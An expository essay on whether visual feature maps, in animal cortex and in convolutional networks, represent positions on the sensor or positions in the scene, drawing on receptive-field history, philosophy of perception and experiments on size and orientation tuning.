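# What an internal feature map is about: positions on the sensor or positions in the scene

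## Receptive fields, tuning and the two ways to read a map

Animal and machine visual systems contain units that each respond to one kind of feature at one place. A cell in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, may fire strongly when a vertical edge appears 5° to the right of where the eye is looking, and hardly at all when the same edge appears elsewhere. A set of units that respond to the same kind of feature, each at its own position, is called a feature map.

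The word "place" is ambiguous here. On the retinal reading, it means a spot in the image on the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, and the cell's firing stands for a vertical edge at that spot. On the scene reading, it means a position outside the eye, and the firing stands for a vertical edge in a certain direction or at a certain location. Both readings fit the same recording, but they differ on what the cell accomplishes. If the cell registers where an edge falls in the image, some other process must locate the object, whereas a map of positions in the room would already account for eye movements.

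### Receptive fields and tuning curves

A unit's receptive field is the set of positions where a stimulus can change the unit's response. The term comes from the study of touch. The physiologist Charles Sherrington used it for the region of skin from which he could elicit a scratch reflex, and Keffer Hartline later applied it to the eye (Ribeiro, Benson and Puckett, 2025, *Human retinotopic mapping*).

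Hartline (1938 and 1940), in papers reprinted in *Excitation and inhibition in the retina*, worked mainly on frogs. He removed an eye, cut it open, and split the optic nerve fibres into ever smaller bundles until only one active fibre remained. Then he moved a small spot of light over the bare retina and measured its position in millimetres from an arbitrary point on the tissue. A fibre responded only when the spot fell within a region roughly a millimetre across, and most strongly near the centre. This receptive field stayed in place, but its size depended on the spot's brightness. For one fibre, dimming the spot to a hundredth of its brightness shrank the field considerably, and a further tenfold dimming abolished the response. Hartline put the light straight onto the receptors, with no scene in front of the eye, so the field could only be a region of the retina and not of a scene.

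A tuning curve is a unit's response plotted against one stimulus variable, such as position, size or orientation. In *Cortical Maps*, Bednar and Wilson (2015) describe measuring one by showing a bar on a monitor at many combinations of horizontal position, vertical position and orientation while an electrode records the cell. Pooling the responses over all orientations gives the preferred position, and plotting the firing rate at that position against orientation gives the orientation tuning curve. Bednar and Wilson also note that "receptive field" can refer more broadly to a region in a space with many dimensions, including colour, contrast and direction of motion. The retinal and scene readings differ over the narrower sense, in which a field is a region of positions.

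Some real cells resemble the edge-preferring cell of the opening example. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) found cells whose receptive field had just two parts, side by side. Light in one part excited the cell, and light in the other inhibited it. The best stationary stimulus was an edge lying exactly along the boundary between the two parts. Slightly changing the edge's position or orientation usually weakened the response greatly.

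### From the retina to the visual field

Researchers usually give positions and sizes in degrees of visual angle, the angle that an object or a gap subtends at the eye. An object of height *h* at distance *d*, seen face on, has a visual angle of 2 arctan(*h*/2*d*), so an object twice as tall and twice as far away subtends the same angle. Hubel and Wiesel's screen stood 1.5 m from the cat, so a point 5° to the right of the centre of gaze was about 13 cm from it on the screen. In the cat, 1 mm of retina corresponds to about 4°, so the same 5° spans about 1.25 mm of tissue. The point therefore has a position in centimetres on the screen, in degrees at the eye and in millimetres on the retina, and while the eye and screen stay still, a fixed rule converts any of these figures into the others.

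The primary visual cortex contains a retinotopic map, which means that neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the retina. The map is not to scale, since far more cortex serves the centre of gaze than the periphery. Bednar and Williams (2016), in *Neural Maps*, distinguish this from a visuotopic map, which follows the visual field, the directions that the eye takes in at a given moment. In their tree shrew example, a bar 3° to the right of the fixation point and 5.5° below it evokes activity around the corresponding spot in the cortex, and the bar's orientation determines which cells near that spot respond. The same arrangement of cells counts as retinotopic or visuotopic depending on whether one labels the cells by positions on the retina or by positions in the visual field.

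The term "receptive field" has drifted from meaning a region of the retina towards meaning a region of the visual field. Hartline used it for a region of the retina. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, still placed it "in the retina", although they gave its size in external degrees and its orientation relative to the animal's skull. Their 1962 paper defines it as a "region of retina (or visual field)". A more recent paper, *Comparing different stimulus configurations for population receptive field mapping in human fMRI*, defines it as an area of the visual field, without mentioning the retina.

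In brain imaging, it is easy to overlook the choice between reading a map as positions on the sensor and reading it as positions in the scene. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygenation in small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons. To estimate a block's "population receptive field", researchers usually model it as a round Gaussian patch with a centre (*x*₀, *y*₀) and a spread σ. They compute how much of the stimulus overlaps the patch at each moment, allow for the slow response of blood flow, and adjust the three numbers until the predicted signal matches the measured one. *Improving the reliability and accuracy of population receptive field measures* (Chang, Fine and Boynton, 2025) describes the result as a region "in visual space". Researchers then commonly plot the centres by distance and angle from the point of fixation, which makes the plot look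 like a chart of the space in front of the observer. But the model would fit equally well if every point were relabelled with the retinal location that receives light from it, so a good fit is not evidence for either reading.

### Why a fixed gaze cannot separate the readings

The sensor does not receive the scene itself. It receives a projection of it, which depends both on what is out there and on how the observer is placed. In symbols,

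*x* = *p*(*s*, *v*),

where *x* is the input at the sensor (the retinal image, or the pixels of a photograph), *s* is the scene, with its objects, surfaces and lighting, and *v* is the set of viewing conditions, such as the direction of gaze, the distance of the eye from the object and the tilt of the head. The function *p* is the optics that turns *s* and *v* into *x*. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* makes the related point that light is an indirect source of information, because the intensity at an image point depends jointly on the shapes and materials of objects and on the illumination.

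For horizontal position alone, the projection is a subtraction. In the notation of *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation*, a target at direction *t* relative to the head, viewed with the eye turned by *e*, has the retinal location *t* − *e*. Retinal locations are named here by the direction their light comes from, because the eye's optics invert the image. Suppose a cell responds best at a retinal location of 5° to the right. When the eye points straight ahead (*e* = 0), the best target is also 5° to the right of the head's midline. When the eye is held 10° to the right, the best target is at 15°. At either eye position, the tuning curve has the same shape whether it is plotted against *t* or *t* − *e*, and only the numbers along the axis differ, by *e*.

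The same holds in general. Let the response be some function *f* of the input, *f*(*x*). If the viewing conditions are held at one value *v*₀, the response becomes *f*(*p*(*s*, *v*₀)), which varies only with the scene *s*, so an experimenter who plots it against scene position will get a good tuning curve. Conversely, a cell that followed scene position would look well tuned to retinal position, provided that each position tested in the scene sends light to its own spot on the sensor, as it does with a flat screen at a fixed distance.

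Standard experiments hold *v* fixed. Hubel and Wiesel paralysed the cats' eye muscles with the relaxant succinylcholine. In the earlier of their two studies, they stimulated cells both by focusing light on the retina with an ophthalmoscope and by projecting spots onto a screen. Whenever they compared the methods on the same cell, the results were similar. The comparison was a valid check on their equipment, but both the retinal and scene readings predict that agreement when the eye is immobile.

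Recording from awake monkeys required a different solution. Wurtz (2009), in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*, recalls training monkeys to stare at a target for several seconds and detect when it dimmed, while he searched for the cell's receptive field with a spot or slit of light. He turned the stimulus off before the animal looked away, because the field would move with its eyes. Fixation is still routine. *Retinotopic Organization of Scene Areas in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* reports maps from four monkeys trained to hold their gaze while a wedge rotated and a ring expanded on the screen. Steady gaze is the right way to measure a field's position and size. To find out which coordinates the field belongs to, an experimenter has to vary *v*, most simply by moving the gaze and seeing whether the preferred screen position moves too.

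Hubel and Wiesel got a little such variation by accident. The relaxant let the cat's eyes diverge slightly and sometimes roll inward, by a combined angle that seldom exceeded 10°. A cell driven by both eyes could then prefer different orientations on the screen through the left eye and the right. The difference always matched the roll they had estimated from photographs of the cat's slit-shaped pupils or from retinal landmarks. This favours retinal coordinates for orientation in those cells, since a cell tuned to the edge's orientation in the room should have preferred the same screen orientation through either eye. The evidence is limited, because it compares two eyes in an anaesthetised animal rather than one eye before and after a movement.

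### Vehicle and content

Even if neighbouring cortical cells serve neighbouring retinal points, it doesn't follow that the map they form is about the retina. That inference confuses a representation's vehicle, the physical state or activity that does the representing, with its content, which is what it represents. For example, a card index of customers can be sorted by surname while each card gives a street address. Someone who knew only how the cards were sorted could not tell whether they were about houses, debts or telephone numbers.

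*Spatiotemporal transformations for gaze control* distinguishes the reference frame a map uses from retinotopy, the anatomical distribution of its signals. It discusses two regions that help to direct the eyes, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Most studies that explicitly tested the reference frame found retinal coordinates for the visual responses in both regions. This conclusion rests on those tests, which could have given a different result even with the same anatomy.

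The distinction between vehicle and content is clearer for orientation. In cats and monkeys, neighbouring cells of the primary visual cortex mostly prefer similar orientations, and the preference changes smoothly across the surface. In rats, Bednar and Wilson report, individual cells are also selective for orientation, but their preferences are scattered with no evident spatial order. Each rat cell's tuning curve still shows that its firing depends on orientation, which the rat's visual cortex would not represent if layout determined what cells stand for.

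The tuning curve does not determine what a neuron's activity represents either. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) observe that it describes a neuron from the experimenter's point of view. They imagine two neurons that respond identically to every stimulus, and so have the same tuning curve, but one has no axon, the fibre through which a neuron sends its output. That neuron's activity can represent something only to the experimenter recording it. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what else determines content. The main candidates include how downstream neurons use the activity and what its biological function is.

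### Coordinate frames

The scene reading comes in several versions, because positions outside the sensor need a point of reference. Eye-centred coordinates are fixed relative to the eye, head-centred coordinates relative to the head, and world-centred coordinates relative to the surroundings. If an animal's head is turned 20° to the left of a fixed direction in the room, and its eyes are turned 10° to the right in its head, then an edge 5° to the right of its line of gaze is 15° to the right in head-centred coordinates and 5° to the left of the fixed direction in the room. Locating the edge in the room also requires its distance.

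The frames differ in which movements alter the coordinates of a stationary object:

| Coordinates of a stationary object | Eye turns in the head | Head turns, carrying the eye with it | Animal walks past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot on the retina | change | change | change |
| Eye-centred direction | change | change | change |
| Head-centred direction | stay the same | change | change |
| World-centred location | stay the same | stay the same | stay the same |

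Real neurons may not fit a single row. *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* allows for intermediate frames, anchored between two body parts. *Nonretinocentric localization of successively presented flashes during smooth pursuit eye movements* cites recordings from the ventral intraparietal area, a single region of the monkey's parietal cortex, where researchers found eye-, head-, body- and world-centred cells as well as intermediate ones.

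The top two rows of the table are identical, and many authors use "retinocentric" and "eye-centred" interchangeably. This is harmless when predicting how a field moves. But a spot on the retina is tissue inside the eye, whereas "5° to the right of the line of gaze" is a direction in the space outside it, so a map of eye-centred directions already falls under the scene reading. The two readings can disagree when something alters the light's path to the eye. Suppose that a prism bends the light from an edge straight ahead so that it lands on the spot that normally receives light from 5° to the right, and the cell fires. On the retinal reading, the cell's response is correct because the image does contain an edge at that spot. If the cell stands for an eye-centred direction, its response misplaces the edge by 5°. Evidence that a field travels with the eye therefore counts against head-centred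 and world-centred coordinates, but doesn't distinguish the retinal reading from the eye-centred scene reading.

### Feature maps in image networks

The same question arises for convolutional networks, artificial neural networks widely used to process images. They slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across their input. At each position, they multiply the weights by the values beneath them and add the products. The resulting grid of numbers, after a simple adjustment in most designs, is one channel of the layer's output and is called a feature map. Bednar and Williams describe their simplest model of a biological map as the same operation. When the filter's centre and surround have opposite signs, the output is the picture with its edges enhanced.

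A unit in such a channel has a row and a column, and it responds to, say, a vertical edge at the corresponding place. That place may be a patch of pixels or a direction in front of the camera, whose position, aim and lens now make up *v*. First-layer units receive only pixels, so when the camera turns, a stationary edge lands on different pixels and drives different units. This does not establish what the activity represents once later layers have combined it with everything else in the image. Photographs also often reach the network with no record of how the camera was aimed. Sliding a test pattern across the pixel grid yields a tuning curve against *x*, much as recording with a fixed gaze does, but it does not show how the unit would respond if the camera moved and the scene stayed the same.

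## What a feature map could be saying: a picture, features at places, or facts about objects

A map's coordinates are only part of its content. When a unit responds to a vertical edge, its activity might be a patch of an internal picture, a mark that a feature is present at a place, or part of a record about an object. The question that separates the retinal and scene readings is slightly different in each case.

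### The binding problem

The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that early vision registers different kinds of feature in separate maps, one for colour, another for orientation, and so on. Separate maps raise the binding problem, which is how vision keeps track of which features go together. Suppose a card shows a red square on the left and a green circle on the right. A system that registered only which features were present would list red, green, square and circle for this card, and the same for one showing a green square beside a red circle. People easily tell the two cards apart, so their vision must also register which colour goes with which shape.

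Treisman's answer was attention. The philosopher Austen Clark describes the search experiments behind it in *A Theory of Sentience* (2000). When one item differed from all the others in a single feature, such as colour, people found it about equally fast however many others there were. When only the combination of features was unique, as with one short green bar among long green bars and red bars of both lengths, search time rose linearly with the number of items. Treisman and her colleague Garry Gelade concluded that people must attend to each location in turn to combine its colour with its size. Their model includes a "master map of locations", which identifies the parts of the colour map and the size map that cover the same place. Clark points out that this requires only some way of matching places across maps, not a central map.

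### One card in three forms

Austen Clark's paper *How do feature maps represent?* compares three accounts of the content of these maps. One comes from Stephen Kosslyn, a psychologist who took part in the long debate over mental imagery. He claims that early visual areas support "depictive" representation: each part of the pattern of activity stands for a part of the thing seen. For the card, the pattern might look like this, with R and G for activity that represents red and green:

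```
R R R R . . . G G .
R R R R . . G G G G
R R R R . . G G G G
R R R R . . . G G .
```

On Clark's own account, feature-placing, the maps attribute features to places. If A is the region on the left and B the region on the right, the content is:

- red at A, with straight edges along A's four sides;
- green at B, with a curved edge around B.

This version mentions edges because Treisman put shape at a higher level than colour or orientation. A single point can be red, but whether something is square depends on relations among many points.

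The third account gives the content as a list of sentences about visual objects:

- object 1 is red, and object 1 is square;
- object 2 is green, and object 2 is circular;
- object 1 is to the left of object 2.

Swapping the two colours changes all three descriptions, so each account can distinguish the cards. The accounts differ over what is red, which is an object in the sentences and a place in feature-placing. The picture has no separate term for the thing that is red, because the patch that carries the colour also helps make up the shape.

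### Does early vision contain pictures?

The case for depiction rests partly on the retinotopic layout of early visual areas and partly on an overlap between the mechanisms of early vision and imagery. Shepard and Metzler (1971) asked people to judge whether two line drawings showed the same solid shape. When the shapes matched, response times rose in proportion to the angle between them, as if people were rotating a mental picture at a steady rate. However, the retinotopic layout is a property of the neural activity that carries the content, and activity can be laid out like a picture without functioning as one.

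Sam Clarke (2021) explains in *Mapping the Visual Icon* that parts of a picture-like representation must themselves picture parts of the thing represented. The same part must also represent several properties at once. In a colour photograph of a cat, for example, the patch that pictures the tail shows its shape, colour and orientation together. Many philosophers accept that the earliest stage of vision, before attention, has such a format. Clarke notes that even the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, perhaps the leading critic of picture-like representations elsewhere in cognition, concedes that some early visual representations have this format.

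If a feature map were a picture, that would explain why an odd item stands out as quickly among thirty items as among three, because a photograph of a crowd needs no more pixels than a photograph of one person. But Clarke argues that this explanation also makes a false prediction. If each patch of the picture carried colour and orientation together, an item with a unique combination of the two should stand out just as readily, and it doesn't. A defender could attribute this to the process that scans the picture, but then the picture alone would no longer explain the fast searches.

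Binding errors support the same conclusion. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) briefly showed people three coloured letters, such as a blue T, a green X and a red O, while preventing them from attending directly to the letters. The participants regularly reported wrong pairings, such as a blue O, and much less often reported colours or letters that were not there. It is hard to see how a colour could be paired with the wrong shape if one patch represented both. People also swap features more often between items that are close together, which suggests that the separate representations still have a spatial structure.

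Clarke therefore replaces the picture with a set of "analogue maps". Each map represents one kind of feature across the visible area. The activity at each location varies with the feature's value there, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. Similar values produce similar activity, which would explain why an odd item stands out only if it differs enough from its neighbours. The maps would also explain why a bright item among dim ones can be easier to find than a dim one among bright ones, if search goes to the strongest activity.

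In *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, Quilty-Dunn accepts that vision sometimes binds features by attributing them to one object, but argues that it also constructs picture-like representations that bind features outside the limits of attention. These would assign each part of the scene a position in a space with several dimensions, such as hue and brightness, without picking out anything that has those properties. The visual system may well use more than one format. If so, Clarke's evidence shows that some early representations keep colour and shape apart, but does not rule out pictures elsewhere in vision.

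Clarke's argument also allows for a milder form of depiction, since his maps still have parts that stand for parts of what they represent, in a matching spatial arrangement. Calling a map a depiction in this sense doesn't settle what it depicts, because the same arrangement can match more than one thing. The block of R's in the grid corresponds part by part to the red square on the card, and equally well to the patch of light that the square casts on the retina.

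### Features at places around the perceiver

Austen Clark asks which region any portion of a feature map maps, and which features it attributes to that region. The first answer works somewhat like a name and the second somewhat like a predicate, although nothing in the brain has to resemble a word. A lioness following a gazelle can pick out its location without having a word for "there".

He answers the first question firmly in favour of the scene. The regions are physical regions in or around the perceiver's body at particular times. Someone who sees a star 4.2 light years away is seeing a region as it was 4.2 years ago. On this view, retinal coordinates and coordinates fixed to the surroundings are two ways of identifying the same places in the surroundings.

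After-images illustrate Clark's distinction between locations on the retina and the places where features appear to be. A camera flash bleaches some receptors, and the viewer then sees a spot that moves whenever the eyes move. The spot's position relative to the retina is constant, and retinal locations help explain why it appears. But the spot appears to be in front of the eyes, on the first surface that a cone of directions from the bleached receptors meets, and it looks larger on a distant wall than on a nearby page.

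To bind red in one map to a vertical edge in another, the visual system needs an index that both maps share, and a position on the retina would do. Matching sight with touch requires a place outside the eye, because touch has no retinal positions. Clark's example is a home mechanic who watches a bolt hole while trying to fit the bolt with an unseen hand. The example supports the scene reading for whatever process coordinates sight with touch, but that process may come well after the early feature maps.

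The feature half of the content can also be read both ways. Surfaces that reflect different mixtures of light can look the same shade, so Clark thinks a patch of uniform colour reveals little about what its parts physically share. The borders between colours are more informative, because they usually mark a real physical difference. He compares colour vision to a satellite image in false colours, which can show accurately where the crops end even though the ground is not red.

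An experiment by Krauskopf (1963) supports this emphasis on borders. Krauskopf surrounded a green disc with a red ring and used mirrors and lenses to keep the border between them on the same receptors as the eye moved. The border faded from view, and then the green vanished, leaving a uniform red, although the light from the disc had not changed. Clark concludes that early vision finds the borders first and then works out the colours between them.

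Suppose an early map's content is "something changes here". A border in the light may come from a change of paint or the edge of a shadow, and on Clark's account vision works out which only after detecting the border. "The light changes here" is true of the retinal image in both cases, but "the surface changes here" is true only if the paint changes.

### Can a place move?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen (2004), in *Objects, Places, and Perception*, agrees with Clark that vision must attribute features to individuals, since "something is red" and "something is square" do not together imply that one thing is both. But he denies that the individuals are generally places. In one experiment he cites, Blaser and colleagues (2000) superimposed two striped patches and gradually changed the colour, orientation and stripe width of each. People could follow either patch as it changed, although both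 occupied the same region. If the features belonged to the region, there would be only one individual, but people distinguish two.

A defender of places could reply that people see the patches at different depths. Cohen counters that in a similar experiment people described the display as flat, and that adding a clear difference in depth did not improve their performance. Twenty years later, however, in *On locational sensory individuals and spacetime*, Cohen (2024) says that decisively ruling out this reply would take further argument, and he rests his case on two other problems.

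One is motion, because vision represents a thrown baseball as a single thing that is first at one place and then at another. A place cannot move, because its position is what makes it the place it is. If vision attributed the ball's whiteness to a region of space and time, it would have to represent one region as occupying several, which is incoherent. Experiments suggest that vision does treat a moving item as one thing, since people recognise a feature faster if it matches one they have just seen on the same item, even when the item appears to have moved in between.

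Cohen considers three replies to this problem. Denying that anything really moves doesn't help, because the problem is about how vision represents the world, and things certainly appear to move. A defender might instead say that vision supplies only a series of places and that later thought supplies the single ball. But Cohen points out that cells in the visual cortex respond to motion, that damage to visual areas can cause motion blindness, and that the recognition advantage can differ from people's conscious judgements about whether they saw one object or two. The third reply is that something moves, but it isn't what bears the features. But if vision already represents a moving thing with a location, it could attribute the whiteness to that thing and wouldn't need places as bearers.

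Feature-placing can account for part of this evidence. Treisman counted relative motion among the simple features, so a map could attribute "moving to the right" to one place and then to the next. But a map that only places features cannot represent that the same thing was at both places, which tracking a ball requires.

Cohen's other problem, which he calls "locations for locations", arises even when nothing moves. Vision represents a baseball as being somewhere by giving it a position. If the features belong to a region instead, vision would have to give that region a position to represent it as being somewhere. Cohen argues that this position would need dimensions beyond those of space and time. Positions in those dimensions would not help guide a hand, and they might need positions of their own, and so on without end.

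Locating each region relative to others avoids the extra dimensions, but fails when there is only one item, such as a red dot on a plain background. It also suggests that the visual system would have to update many relations at once whenever something moved. Tracking should then become exponentially harder as the number of moving items grows, but Cohen finds no evidence that it does.

This second problem seems less damaging than the one about motion, because it assumes that vision represents the bearer of a feature as being at a location. In "red at A", the redness is attributed to the place A itself, and A is not given a position in turn. Clark could accept that vision distinguishes A from B without accepting that it locates A at some other place.

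### Places before objects

Cohen proposes instead that the individuals are usually objects. He draws on Pylyshyn's theory that vision has four or five "visual indices", which attach to items and stay with them as they move, much as a pointing finger can follow a bird. In a typical experiment, several identical shapes appear, some of them flash briefly to mark them as targets, and then all of them move unpredictably. People can track up to five targets among ten items. Pylyshyn proposes that the flash attaches an index to each target. The index does not depend on a description of the item, so the item can change colour or position without being lost. This accounts for the baseball directly, and it allows two patches to share a region.

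It is much less plausible as an account of early feature maps. Before an index can attach to an item, vision has to separate the item from its background. That involves finding edges, which means comparing light levels at far more than four or five places. Cohen credits this argument to Clark and accepts it, granting that regions bear at least some features at these early stages. In 2024 he again lists, as one attraction of treating places as the bearers of features, that early vision represents retinotopic locations before it represents objects. His objections therefore apply mainly to the view that places bear features at later stages, where vision tracks whole things.

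Although objects such as baseballs are in the scene and not on the retina, a feature map that represents facts about objects could still be about positions on the sensor. Pylyshyn notes that researchers have used the related term "proto-object" for "clusters of proximal features", groups of features at the sensor that help vision detect real objects later. An index could follow such a cluster across the retinal image. When the eyes are still, following the cluster produced by a ball can't be distinguished from following the ball itself.

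Cohen offers a reason to reject the retinal reading even at the early stages. He argues that receptive fields or groups of retinal cells cannot be the bearers of light levels, because a light level, or luminance, belongs to something in the world and not to the visual system. Luminance is a property of the surface or lamp that the light comes from, but the image on the retina also has a light level, which depends on that luminance and on the width of the pupil. Someone who favours the retinal reading can say that the early map represents this second light level, at a spot on the retina, and Cohen's argument does not rule this out.

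## How the choice of reading changes size and orientation tuning

A unit tuned to size could respond to a ball's size in centimetres or to the size of its retinal image in degrees. A unit tuned to orientation could likewise respond to a leaning post's angle to gravity or to the angle of its image relative to the retina's vertical. Moving the object away changes the size of its image, and tilting the observer's head changes the image's orientation, but the object's size and its angle to gravity stay the same. The retinal and scene readings therefore predict different tuning curves under these changes.

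### Size tuning at two distances

Measurements at a single viewing distance cannot show whether a unit prefers an angular size or a physical size. Suppose a unit responds best to a 5 cm object 57 cm away. The object spans 2 arctan(5/114), or about 5°, so "prefers 5°" and "prefers 5 cm" both describe the data. Experimenters favour this distance because 1 cm on the screen covers about 1°. According to *Difference thresholds in 3D space depend on perceived size, not depth*, the vast majority of animal studies of the retinotopic map in V1, the primary visual cortex, used a single viewing distance, typically 57 cm.

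At 114 cm, the two readings make different predictions. On the retinal reading, the unit still responds most to a 5° image, which now requires a 10 cm object. On the scene reading, it still responds most to a 5 cm object, which now spans only 2.5°. The table gives both predictions, as percentages of the maximum response, for an imaginary unit whose response halves when the object is half or twice the preferred size.

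| Object's height | Angle at 57 cm | Response at 57 cm, either reading | Angle at 114 cm | Response at 114 cm, retinal reading | Response at 114 cm, scene reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 2.5° | 50 | 1.25° | 6 | 50 |
| 5 cm | 5° | 100 | 2.5° | 50 | 100 |
| 10 cm | 10° | 50 | 5° | 100 | 50 |
| 20 cm | 20° | 6 | 10° | 50 | 6 |

The experimenter needs to measure the whole size tuning curve at each distance, to see whether its peak moves. A weaker response to a single image size is ambiguous. If the image stays at 5° while the distance doubles, the retinal reading predicts no change and the scene reading predicts that the response will halve. But the response would also fall in a cell that prefers 5° at every distance and fires less for distant things.

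Shingo Tanaka and Ichiro Fujita (2015) measured such curves in monkeys, in a mid-level visual area called V4. They showed each eye a random dot pattern, with a small offset between the two patterns that made a patch look nearer or farther away without changing any cue available to one eye alone. Neuronline's *Why Is the Size of an Object Unchanged* reports that most of the neurons preferred larger images when the patch looked nearer and smaller images when it looked farther away. The scene reading predicts a shift in that direction. Osaka University's *Why is an object's size perceived the same* (2015) concludes that V4 cells respond to the size of the object rather than the size of its image, but that would also require a shift of the right amount. A cell whose preference fell from 5° to 4° when the distance doubled would fit neither reading.

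Some cells in the monkey's face-processing areas also seem to follow physical size. *Encoding of 3D physical dimensions by face-selective cortical neurons* describes tests of 87 neurons with faces of nine sizes at nine simulated distances. Physical size significantly affected the responses of 81 neurons. Among faces with the same visual angle, however, the larger ones are always farther away, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of distance. For one example neuron, though, the response changed only modestly when the face's physical size stayed the same and its visual angle varied by a factor of two.

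A cell could also give a steady response without using distance. When a car drives away, its image and that of the person beside it both shrink, but the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Vighneshvel and Arun (2015), in *Coding of relative size in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, tested neurons with two-part shapes in which each part could be either of two sizes. Tuning tended to be more consistent when both parts grew or shrank together than when only one did. A cell tuned to this ratio would pass many tests of size constancy, but the ratio is present in the image as well as in the scene.

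### Spheres in a hallway

In human V1, activity can follow an object's perceived angular size, which is how much of the view it seems to fill, rather than the size of its image or its physical size. Murray, Boyaci and Kersten (2006), in *The representation of perceived angular size in human primary visual cortex*, showed five people a computer-rendered hallway with a sphere at the front or the back. Both spheres spanned 6.5°, but the one at the back looked farther away and larger. To measure perceived angular size rather than perceived physical size, participants adjusted the front sphere until they judged that the two images would overlap exactly if moved to the same place on the screen. By this measure, the back sphere looked at least 17% larger.

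During fMRI, participants looked at the centre of each sphere while a checkerboard pattern on it flickered. The researchers compared activity in five regions of V1 that respond to points increasingly far from the centre of gaze. Activity for the back sphere extended 20% further out on average, even though both images were the same size. For comparison, when participants saw flat discs on a grey background, a disc 25% wider than another also produced an average difference of 20%. When the researchers replaced the hallway with two converging lines, which weakened the illusion, the difference in V1 fell to 9%.

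If V1 followed only the size of the image, there should have been no difference. If it followed physical size, the difference should have matched the ratio of the depicted distances, since a sphere that looks twice as far away must be twice as wide to span the same angle. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* describes the suggestion that V1 is "a size map rather than a retinal map", where "size" means perceived angular size, the share of the view that an object seems to occupy.

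Attention may explain part of the effect, because it changes activity in V1 and might spread more widely over a sphere that looks larger. Fang, Boyaci and colleagues (2008), in *Attention-dependent representation of a size illusion in human V1*, replaced the spheres with rings. A shift in activity is easier to see with a ring, which covers a narrow range of eccentricities rather than everything from the centre of gaze to its edge. The activity moved outward for the far ring and inward for the near one. A demanding task at the centre of gaze significantly reduced the effect. Fang and colleagues suggest that the task reduced activity in the higher areas that process depth, and so reduced their feedback to V1. Whatever the mechanism, the map's scale depends on what the observer is doing as well as on the retinal image.

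Recordings from single cells show how activity could spread across the map. Ni, Murray and Horwitz (2014), in *Object-centered shifts of receptive field positions in monkey primary visual cortex*, found that V1 receptive fields moved towards the centre of a ring when it was at the back of a corridor and outward when it was at the front. With the ring at the back, a cell whose field normally lies just outside it can therefore respond to it, so the activity reaches further across the cortex. *The mechanisms of size constancy*, a review, explains that size tuning shifts too, because a cell preferring a medium ring on a plain background needed a smaller ring at the back, and a larger one at the front, to respond equally strongly. The scene reading predicts a shift in this direction, as the table shows.

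Depth may not be the cause, though. *An attentional approach to geometrical illusions* proposes that objects surrounded by small or densely packed elements draw more focused attention, which makes them look larger. It cites the shifts in receptive fields as support. *Perceiving object size in pictures involves high-level processing* suggests that the V1 effect may come from how V1 cells filter nearby lines in the picture. It proposes testing this by turning the picture upside down, which disrupts the high-level contribution to the illusion but not the filtering. If the V1 effect stayed the same, filtering would be the better explanation.

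After-images look larger on more distant surfaces, so they can be used to change apparent size without a picture. *The mechanisms of size constancy* reports that Sperandio and colleagues (2012) found that V1 activity changed with an after-image's apparent size. The review adds that apparent size can change almost in proportion to real distance, whereas pictorial illusions typically change it by only 10 to 45%, probably because other cues reveal that the picture is flat. The after-image result is good evidence that apparent size affects V1 without any drawn perspective, although the fMRI signal may partly reflect input from other areas and not the firing of V1 cells.

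The effect doesn't extend to every illusion of position, so V1 doesn't represent apparent position in general. Ho and Schwarzkopf (2022), in *The human primary visual cortex (V1) encodes the perceived position*, found that V1 activity was consistent with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line. They found no such match for the curveball illusion, in which a moving object seems to stray from its true path.

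### Orientation tuning with the head tilted

Tilting the observer distinguishes the two readings for orientation, as changing the viewing distance does for size. Suppose a unit prefers a vertical edge when the head is upright, and the head then tilts 25° clockwise. If the unit's preference is fixed to gravity, the best edge on the screen is still vertical. If it is fixed to the retina, the best edge turns with the eye. The eye turns less than the head because it partly counter-rolls, rotating in its socket against the tilt. With 6° of counter-roll, the retina and the best edge turn 19° clockwise.

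| Preferred edge is fixed to | Best edge on screen, head 25° clockwise | Best edge on screen, head 25° anticlockwise | Change between tilts |
|---|---|---|---|
| the retina | 19° clockwise | 19° anticlockwise | 38° |
| the head | 25° clockwise | 25° anticlockwise | 50° |
| gravity | vertical | vertical | 0° |

Counter-roll is a confound because it brings the retinal prediction closer to the gravitational one. If the eyes rolled back by the full 25°, the image would not rotate on the retina, and a cell with purely retinal tuning would look aligned with gravity.

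Emonds, Srinath and colleagues ran this test in anterior inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of object vision in primates (*Object representation in a gravitational reference frame*, 2023). For each neuron, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied the most effective shapes, to find a three-dimensional object that drove it strongly. They then showed the object at different orientations while the monkey, strapped into a rotating chair with its whole body tilted 25° to one side or the other, looked at a central dot. They compared each neuron's tuning curves from the two tilts, first with orientation measured relative to gravity and then relative to the retina.

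Photographs of the iris showed that the eyes counter-rolled by 6°. The researchers couldn't take such detailed photographs during the recordings, but they tried a range of corrections on the data. Neurons with retinal tuning matched best across the tilts at a correction of 6°, which suggests that the eyes rolled by a similar amount during the recordings.

In the main test, the object stood on textured ground with a visible horizon. Emonds and colleagues also tested objects on a plain background. In a third test, they kept the monkey upright and tilted the pictured ground and horizon instead, so "gravity" there means the vertical implied by the picture.

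| Test | Neurons | Aligned with gravity only | Aligned with the retina only | Aligned with both | Aligned with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted monkey, full scene | 89 | 33 | 11 | 8 | 37 |
| Tilted monkey, object alone | 99 | 32 | 14 | 7 | 46 |
| Upright monkey, tilted scene | 228 | 43 | 67 | 13 | 105 |

The abstract's figure of 63% aligned with gravity is a share of the 52 neurons that were consistent in at least one frame in the main test. The same aligned neurons make up 37% of all 89 neurons. The gravity analysis also compared seven orientations, while the retinal analysis compared five. When the researchers used five for both, 23 neurons aligned with gravity only and 11 with the retina only, so about twice as many still aligned with gravity.

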